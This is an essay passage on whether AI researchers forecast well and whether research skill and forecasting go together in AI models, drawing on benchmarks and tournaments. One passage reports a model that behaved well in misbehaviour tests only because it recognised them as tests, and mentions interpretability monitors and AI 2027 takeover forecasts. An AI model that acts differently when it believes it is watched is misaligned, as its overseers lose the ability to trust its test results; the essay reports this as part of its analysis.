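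The date of the first Soviet nuclear weapon therefore depended heavily on a political question that the forecasters mostly ignored. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) says only the Air Force got the date right. Its estimate could have come from self-interest, however. Gordin notes that the Air Force, which would deliver American nuclear weapons, stood to gain from a short estimate, while the Navy stood to gain from a long one.

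### Geoffrey Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton's advice about radiologists is probably the best-known case of a great AI researcher being wrong about society. Hinton worked on neural networks for decades while most of the field thought they were unpromising, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for that work. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

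Ten years later, the advice looks bad. Radiologists in the United States earned an average of $571,000 in 2025 and demand for them is growing fast, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. A column by Dans (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists*, puts the growth in demand since the prediction at 26%. But critics sometimes overstate the case. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, cites a shortage of 600 imaging technicians around San Francisco, but technicians operate the scanners, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret the images.

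The technical half of the forecast is harder to score because Hinton did not specify what AI would do better. According to Wu's *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (2026), AI systems can now find abnormalities, measure tumours and pick out urgent scans, and some draft a first interpretation. Nearly all radiologists use AI daily, according to Dans. But the radiologist Curtis Langlotz, quoted in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), thinks detection tools can in some ways slow radiologists down, because somebody has to work out which detections are false. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

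Even if AI had beaten radiologists at reading scans by 2021, that alone would not have meant hospitals should stop training them. The decision also depends on who is legally responsible for a missed tumour, what other work radiologists do, and whether doctors order more scans when each one becomes cheaper to read, none of which researchers learn from experiments on neural networks.

Hinton also gave this advice without accounting for the harm it would do if he was wrong. A doctor who began specialist training in 2016 would have qualified around 2021 and might then work for 35 years. If hospitals had followed his advice, they would now be missing five years' worth of new radiologists, about one in seven of a workforce of constant size. Training more radiologists than hospitals needed would have done much less harm.

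Hinton's long commitment to neural networks was also a forecast, which most of his colleagues rejected and which proved correct. He therefore foresaw the direction of a research field but misjudged the future of a profession. This fits the idea that the skills are separate, but people remember both forecasts because of how they turned out.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project

Daniel Kokotajlo, who trained in philosophy, is known for forecasts rather than experiments. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", an imagined history of the next five years of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, someone who didn't check the date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of what then happened. He correctly predicted, for example, US export controls on advanced chips.

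Kokotajlo's forecast also contained mistakes. He got the date of the export controls wrong. He expected AI to match expert players of Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, in 2025, but it played at a high human level in 2022. AI propaganda has also had less effect than he expected.

Astral Codex Ten's author later worked with Kokotajlo, so he is not a neutral judge. Readers also noticed the essay because it held up, and nobody seems to have scored it against other forecasts from 2021. It is a story without probabilities, so it can't be given a Brier score. Still, luck is a poor explanation for getting several successive years roughly right, even if many of the details followed from one correct belief, that larger language models would keep improving. Kokotajlo's case shows that a person can forecast technical progress well without a record of experimental research.

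OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the essay. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a more ambitious scenario in which AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. The authors later added a note clarifying that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year, but thought the probability would reach 50% somewhat later.

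Unlike most public forecasters, those at AI Futures Project have repeatedly graded their own predictions. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the pace of change in various quantities with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and put real progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something that takes ten months in the scenario takes about 15 in reality. AI scored 74.5% on a test of fixing software by mid-2025, compared with 85% in the scenario. But OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

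The 65% depends heavily on the method. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the authors preferred to average over categories. One category, how much AI speeds up AI research, was far behind. One of the graders said in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario. In April 2026, *AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside count, rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, four as behind, and the rest as just emerging or too early to test.

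In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of AI progress to between 70% and 90% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. The scenario described coding in early 2026 accurately, but its biggest numerical error was about how much AI would matter to the public. It also wrongly predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026. Respondents to the 2025 survey of AI progress were also more accurate about technical tests than about public opinion, but they badly underestimated revenue, which *AI 2027* got nearly right for OpenAI.

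The authors have moved their forecasts later and then earlier. In January 2026, Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they had pushed back their forecast for autonomous coding to the early 2030s. By April, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down.

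Accurate forecasters revise often, but a group that has published several dates can later cite whichever turns out best, so a fair score would have to count every version. The changes in the project's dates also came largely from new estimates of how much AI speeds up research, which is very hard to measure. The project's grades are therefore much less certain than they look when given as a percentage.

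### Dario Amodei on code

Dario Amodei has a stronger research record than Kokotajlo. He helped lead the work on OpenAI's early language models and on the laws describing how such models improve with size, and he now runs Anthropic. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of "the code" within three to six months, and that it might write essentially all of it within twelve months.

Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. If he meant all the world's software, the forecast had clearly failed by its September 2025 deadline. That October, he said it had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. If he meant only that code, he was forecasting work he could observe and partly control, which requires much less foresight. The second half of the forecast can't be proven wrong, because he said only that it might happen.

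"Writing" is also ambiguous, because an AI model can produce 90% of the lines while engineers still spend most of their day deciding what to build and checking the results. That share need not make anyone ten times as productive. In an April 2026 survey that the AI Futures Project cites, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their coding about four times as fast, though the project suspects that they overestimate the effect. Amodei was right that AI would rapidly take over programming, but his forecast was too early for software in general.

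Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction, defines the prediction more precisely so that it can be tested, and argues that it is unlikely to come true. The deadline has not yet passed. Amodei also has reasons to sound bold that a university researcher lacks, since a company that seems close to transforming the world can raise money more easily. This makes his public statements a less reliable measure of his judgement, though it doesn't show that he was insincere.

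### When researchers give up a goal

A research agenda tests both technical skill and forecasting, because its results are useful only if the science works and works in time. Many leading interpretability researchers once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, so that they could verify, for example, that a model wasn't deceiving its users. The introduction to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company's interpretability team publishes its work, states that nobody really knows how large language models work and that the team aims to change this. The field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years.

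In July 2025 Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of this aim was probably dead. Late that year the team announced a change of direction, which Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. They had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a network's internal activity into concepts that people can understand. At first they measured how accurately the technique could reconstruct that activity, which Nanda thinks taught them little. When they then tried using it, they found it was good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but much simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

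Work at Anthropic had also impressed Nanda. The company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model behaved perfectly in tests for misbehaviour, but only because it recognised them as tests. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on test-like and ordinary prompts and subtracted the difference, which took no detailed understanding of the network. The model then stopped treating the tests as tests, so they became informative again.

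Anthropic's interpretability team followed on 3 December 2026 with *Interpretability team priorities update*, in which team member Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team would instead concentrate on safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Lindsey reported more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic was already building monitors on these tools, though the team did not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

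One can read this history as a failed strategic forecast. Some of the field's best researchers spent years on a goal they later judged out of reach, while simple alternatives already existed. Two follow-up papers corrected errors in one of Nanda's papers, but nobody had a comparable way to test the field's overall aim. This contrast between ordinary research and strategy supports Nanda's argument about feedback.

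But Nanda had previously thought that the ambitious aim was unlikely to succeed, though it would matter enormously if it did. A project with a one-in-ten chance of success will usually fail, so its failure doesn't show that the odds were wrong or the attempt foolish. Some of the evidence also became available only recently, because older models were much worse at recognising tests. Both teams publicly announced their change of course and gave their reasons.

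We could tell the two readings apart if the researchers had written down, in about 2021, how likely they thought a near-complete explanation was and by when. Without such numbers, the original bet is hard to fault. It is easier to criticise how long they took to test it, since the comparison with simple methods needed no new discovery. The fact that both teams changed course is weaker evidence than it seems, because they did not decide independently. Nanda's reasons included Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

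Nanda's team now tries to turn strategic questions into experimental ones. They start with a goal that would matter for safety, such as stopping a model from suspecting that it is being tested. They then look for a task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal, and check after about two weeks whether they have learned anything useful. This gives them some of the feedback that strategy usually lacks, but they still have to predict which problems will matter once AI is far more capable, which a two-week project can't test.

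## AI systems as a test of whether the abilities separate

A tester can quickly give many AI models the same research problem and the same set of political forecasting questions. Hardly anyone has tested people this way. AI models acquire their abilities very differently from people, but their results can still show whether doing well at research goes with doing well at forecasting.

### Correlations between benchmarks

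Models that do well on one benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems, usually do well on others. Epoch AI calculated the correlations between models' rankings on 15 benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank in coding as its rank on another coding test. If a single ability caused all these correlations, it would account for about 68% of the differences between models, compared with 40–60% for general mental ability in people.

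Much of this agreement arises because newer models do better than older ones on both kinds of test. Suppose companies release three generations of models, and each generation averages two points higher than the last on both a mathematics test and a forecasting test. Within each generation, scores on each test have a standard deviation of one point, and a model's score on one test is unrelated to its score on the other. The rank correlation between the two tests across all three generations would still be about 0.75.

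Epoch AI warns that its own figures include models released years apart, which differ on almost any task. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). The figures also rest on few observations, since a pair of benchmarks needed only five models in common. Two unrelated rankings of five models will correlate at 0.7 or more about one time in nine.

Comparing two adult researchers is more like comparing two models from the same year. Epoch AI's medians don't isolate such models, and none of its four categories is devoted to forecasting. So the figures show that AI abilities have risen together over time, but not that the best research model in a given month is also the best forecaster.

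### When more capable models forecast worse

More capable models can even make worse forecasts. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, ranked about thirty models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and asked them to continue series of numbers. In one experiment, the numbers came from 50 simulated epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. The models saw only the first 60 steps, while infections were still rising, without being told what the numbers meant. The correlation between general capability and accuracy was −0.62, compared with +0.61 on series that grew in a straight line before a similar fall.

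The models gave each forecast as a range from a low to a high estimate. More capable models were better at detecting exponential growth and raised their high estimates accordingly, but their low estimates were about the same as those of weaker models. When infections fell, the high estimates were far too high. Similarly, an AI researcher who forecasts by extending a trend in benchmark scores will be accurate until progress suddenly slows.

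Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models were worse at forecasting COVID-19 cases, American house prices before the crash, and prices during hyperinflation (correlations from −0.54 to −0.67). They had chosen these cases because the trend reversed, which favours any forecaster who doubts trends. Measles in the United States from 1928 to 1962 was a fairer test, because they used all 1,339 outbreak seasons with adequate data. More capable models forecast measles better two weeks ahead (a correlation of 0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41).

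Part of the problem was that the models hadn't been told what they were forecasting. When Merrill and colleagues told them that the measles figures described a communicable disease, the correlation at 20 weeks shrank from −0.50 to −0.08. For COVID-19, naming the country and starting date changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. But naming the country made no difference for hyperinflation, although the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its central forecasts were about seven million times too high. The statisticians whom Kahneman and Tversky tested also failed to apply rules they knew.

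The scoring affects whether a tester notices this weakness. On questions about a computer strategy game, more capable models were more accurate when the answer was yes or no (0.45) but less accurate when they had to give a full range for a distant turn (−0.42). If a yes-or-no question asks whether the Romans' treasury will be larger than it was earlier in the game, a forecast a million times too high is penalized no more than one slightly too high. Most tournaments for people also use questions with a few fixed answers, so the same weakness could go unnoticed in human forecasters.

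### Choosing and interpreting experiments

Most tests of AI research mix judgement with programming. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two by giving the programming to a second model. The model under test chooses an experiment and describes it in words. The second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single processor and reports the result. The tested model then plans its next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of processor time. The eight problems include selecting training data and making a model resist manipulative prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that no model can learn the solutions in advance.

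They also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem under the same conditions as the models, after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading. The experts could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. Models were compared with the best expert attempt on each problem. If that attempt needed 40 hours of processor time to reach a score and a model needed 20 to reach the same score, the model counts as twice as efficient.

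Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. If anything, the comparison favoured people, because Jaffe and Sherburn kept only the best of about three experts on each problem but averaged the model's results over six runs. The interval is wide mainly because efficiency often differed by a factor of ten or more between problems. Even within machine learning, a model's taste may range from excellent to poor depending on the problem.

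Models' efficiency has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Recent gains have therefore been larger in how quickly models reach a good result than in how good their final results are.

The strongest experts were still better at judging whether a result was real. They first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result. Neither group was very original. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, and 72% of the experts' submissions combined known methods much as published.

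TasteVal is also a rare test of Nanda's claim that some good researchers do much worse without feedback. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Both models usually built their own tests to replace the missing score, but they still lost about half their efficiency. Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the best experts' efficiency to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never attempted this version, so they might have lost just as much.

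TasteVal sets the problem, so it doesn't test the choice of problem, which is part of research taste. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) came closer to testing this by giving six models seven recent papers on language processing and asking them to propose follow-up experiments, predict which would succeed and rank them. Another system then attempted all 415 experiments, and AI judges considered 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The experiments the models ranked first matched the judges' favourites more often than random picks would have, but not measurably more often than the ones the models had written first. Because the judges were AI models, the study can't show that human researchers would have agreed with them.

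### Predicting the results of machine-learning experiments

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 ideas for changing programs that solve machine-learning problems, such as identifying dog breeds or estimating taxi fares. AI models proposed and carried out the ideas. Five models then read the code, the idea and the current score, and predicted the program's score after each change.

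The table gives the results for the 269 ideas that Bansal and colleagues could use. R² is the share of the variation in a model's predictions that the real results explain, from 0 to 1. The last column gives an estimate of how good the idea a model rates highest would be, where 100% means it is always the best idea and 0% means it is no better than a random choice.

| Model | Right about the direction | R² | Predicted size of a change, relative to its real size | Gain from the model's favourite idea |
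|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 36% |

All five models predicted the direction of a change better than its size, which they underestimated. Similarly, the programmers in METR's trial were better at comparing tasks than at judging how much AI would help. Performance again depended heavily on the problem. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one problem and 0.02 on another, so its average is of little use for predicting how well it would do on a new one.

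Bansal and colleagues had asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, so that the set would contain both improvements and failures. Researchers normally choose between ideas that are all meant to help, which is harder. No humans made predictions about these results, so the 82% can't be compared with the 49% that Wen and colleagues' experts achieved on published ideas.

*TasteVal* provides some evidence that prediction and experimental skill go together. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. The best model closed about half the gap between a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, and the limit set by chance variation. Newer models were better at both predicting scores and choosing experiments, but pooling old and new models would make the two skills look linked even if they were otherwise unrelated. A test on a single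 model avoids this problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it began to write down numerical predictions of the results and became 1.38 times as efficient. However, the margin of error includes no improvement, and the model also read much more widely, which may account for any gain.

### Predicting scientific advances

A model may reason well about a field's methods without being able to predict its discoveries. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test called CUSP from 4,760 findings in eight sciences, published between January 2024 and March 2026. They turned each finding into several kinds of question and scored six models on questions about findings that appeared after the models' training data ended.

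GPT-5.4 picked the method behind an advance from four options 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But it was right 49% of the time about whether an advance would occur by a given date, and no model did better than 53%. Answering "no" to everything would have been right 57% of the time. Models also predicted dates that were too late, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 36 months for the older GPT-4o.

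The way Wu and colleagues made the questions may explain much of this apparent split between scientific knowledge and foresight. The correct answer was "yes" for a real finding and "no" for an altered version of it. One question asked whether a method would show that certain drugs made morphine and fentanyl relieve pain better in mice without more side effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered "no" because such a specific result seemed unlikely to appear by the deadline, but the finding was real. A careful human forecaster would probably have given the same answer. Telling a real finding from a slightly altered one also has little in common with judging whether a technology is feasible.

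GPT-5.4 was right only about 50% of the time even on findings published before its training data ended, which it might have read about. This strengthens the doubt, because a model that scores at chance on both past and future findings isn't showing a weakness specific to forecasting.

The timing of the test also partly explains the late dates. Every finding in it had appeared by March 2026, and GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025. For findings that appeared after August 2025, a sensible guess could be at most about seven months too early but many years too late, which alone would push the average towards lateness.

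All six models are also older than the best models in the studies by Jaffe and Sherburn and by Bansal and colleagues. The 79% result holds up best against these objections, but it concerns methods rather than events. Given that a problem would be solved, GPT-5.4 was good at recognising how, which is closer to research taste than to strategic judgement.

### Matching superforecasters on world events

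ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on real events. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices or conflict records. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and often concern unique events. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the difference between the best systems and the superforecasters was no longer statistically significant. A system built by Cassi AI became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

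The institute warned that superforecasters had last answered its questions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the different questions asked since then. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters had mostly worked alone and hardly updated their forecasts, which is not how they usually work. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

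Another objection is that ForecastBench shows participants the market price of each question, so a system can do well by copying it. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how much seeing the price adds to a system's score. The table uses ForecastBench's index, on which higher is better.

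| Forecaster on market questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Anyone who answers 50% to everything | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Ordinary models hardly beat someone who knows nothing unless they were given the price, and even then they would have done slightly better by copying it. Of 527 entries with enough answers to test, 442 were clearly less accurate than the price, and none was clearly more accurate after Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest to matching the price's accuracy.

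The superforecasters had seen the price too, so copying the price can't explain why Cassi AI's system matched them. But anyone who could read the price could have gained more than four-fifths of the superforecasters' lead over always forecasting 50%. So the match shows only that the AI and human forecasters were equally good on the small remainder, where a few questions can change the ranking.

Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. The AI system did as well as the market, but its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market data. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a cut, while market prices implied a probability in the low nineties. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but one such success is weak evidence because a 100% forecast is also the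 one penalized most when wrong.

### The 2026 tournaments

Live tournaments avoid the frozen comparison. The forecasting website Metaculus runs one called FutureEval, which pits ten professional forecasters, whom it chose for their records, against a team of the ten best AI systems. A team score of −20 means that the AI team gave the actual outcomes about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and 0 means equal accuracy. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these scores for the AI team:

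| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference was far too small to distinguish from luck, but four of the ten professionals scored higher than every individual AI system. A team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.1, so averaging many forecasts did not make up for including weak forecasters.

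AI systems did even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. On 20 August 2026, with the summer contest still running, they held five of the top ten places, including first, according to de Neufville, who works with a company that builds such systems. That company came third in the spring contest. De Neufville thinks people can no longer dismiss AI forecasters, but he compares these results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head competitions.

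By late 2026, the best AI systems had roughly reached the level of the best human forecasters on questions about the next few months. In Jaffe and Sherburn's results, the best models that year were at or above expert level at choosing experiments. Both abilities improved quickly, but this doesn't show that one depends on the other, since almost everything AI companies measure improved over the same period.

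### Reasoning without feedback

Long-range strategy involves arguments that nobody can check against events. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, built a measure of how well models handle such arguments, combining three tests:

- One test, with 60% of the weight, has models rate 1,461 objections to short texts on subjects such as philosophy and the risks of AI. A model scores well if its ratings match those of experts.
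- Another, with 20%, checks whether a model's probabilities and preferences are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't think it more likely that two things will both happen than that one of them will.
- The remaining 20% comes from multiple-choice questions about unusual decisions, such as what to do when another copy of the same model faces the same choice.

A score of 0 is equivalent to guessing, and Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91, because the experts' ratings are noisy. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August, at 73.6. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024 with no sign of levelling off.

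Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many outside tests, but each company had another model with a higher Conceptual Reasoning Index. Comparing models from the same company avoids much of the problem with pooling old and new ones, so this is better evidence that the abilities separate than a correlation across several years would be. Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision questions correctly, so its lower score probably comes mostly from weaker results on judging arguments or on consistency.

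The separation may be small, though. Fable 5 refused some questions, and Cooper and colleagues filled the gaps with answers from Opus 5, so Fable 5's score partly reflects Opus 5's answers. The largest test also depends heavily on the judgment of Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all the objections. The experts agreed with each other more than with the models, but experts in the same field may have the same blind spots.

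The index covers only part of strategic judgement. Following an argument about AI risk is useful to a strategist, but none of the three tests involves predicting what a finance minister will do next year. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy.

Cooper and colleagues expect models to be worse where nobody can check the answers, because AI training depends on reliable feedback. They cite METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February and March 2026. It found that AI agents had significantly worse judgement than human experts, but were exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to check. Most of TasteVal's problems are of this kind, which may be why models already beat experts on TasteVal.

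### General progress or special training

According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasting systems are usually general models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides them through a long research process. Cassi AI's system, for instance, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters it, and combines forecasts from several models. If such programs produced most of the gains, the recent results would reflect good engineering more than a link between general ability and forecasting.

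The general model seems to matter most. Metaculus' *FutureEval*, which summarises three years of tests, concludes that better instructions can't make a weaker model as good as the best ones, and that extra software helps only with the right underlying model. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best systems built on GPT-5 beat a simple version of the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. General models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the tournament's organisers estimated that good software was equivalent to about nine months of model progress.

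Training a model specifically to forecast also improves its forecasts, within limits. Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on questions with known answers, and its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a general model. The test used past questions, so information about the outcomes could have leaked into the search results. If the result holds up, a model can get much better at forecasting without getting better at anything else, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that forecasting is just general ability applied to events.

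Access to information made the largest difference on ForecastBench's market questions, where seeing the market price alone added 16 points. Keeping up with the news had also helped the Good Judgment Project's volunteers.

Research taste also rises with general ability. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models' research efficiency doubled with every 15.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index before December 2025, and has doubled with every 4.6 points since. This may be because companies have started to train models in ways that specifically help research, or because a point on the index now represents a larger gain in ability than it used to.

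Merrill and colleagues used the same index, which allows a rough estimate of the link between research taste and forecasting. Accuracy in their strategy game correlated with the index at 0.45 on yes-or-no questions and −0.42 on distant, open-ended ones. If research taste and forecasting share only general ability, the correlation between them can't exceed 0.45 on the first kind of question and would be negative on the second. These figures are only a rough guide because the two studies tested different models, but they suggest that models with better research records tend to forecast simple events better, and that this link is much weaker, or even reversed, when a trend breaks.

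### What carries over to people

Some of these findings concern the tasks more than the systems that attempt them, and these are the safest to apply to people. Anyone who confidently extends an exponential trend will be badly wrong if it reverses. Researchers who use scores to guide their work will make slower progress when a score is missing. A yes-or-no test will fail to reveal the same mistakes in people as in models.

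Technical and strategic ability could be strongly correlated across AI models and still only weakly correlated across people. A company trains each model on mathematics, code, history and politics together, so a larger model with more training tends to be better at all of them. A person who spends ten years studying neural networks can't spend those years studying trade law, which weakens the correlation in people and has no close equivalent in AI. Gaps in knowledge are also a main reason to expect researchers to be weak at strategy, but all the leading models have been trained on an enormous amount of text about governments.

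Thirty models from a handful of companies also provide less evidence than thirty independently developed models would, because models from one company share data and training methods. Merrill and colleagues checked for this by comparing models within single companies and within the Llama 3.1 family, where both larger size and the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant made forecasts of reversing trends worse. Epoch AI's benchmark correlations include no such check.

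AI forecasters may also reach their results differently from people. De Neufville, who a year earlier thought the best models couldn't compete with the best people, now thinks hard-to-explain judgement matters less to forecasting than it seemed. People often use judgement because a full analysis would take too long, while an AI system can do a week's research in half an hour. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. If de Neufville is right, some of what people admire as political instinct is a substitute for research they don't have time to do. A technical researcher who lacks that instinct could then make up part of the difference by doing the research or having an AI system do it, at least on questions about the next few months.
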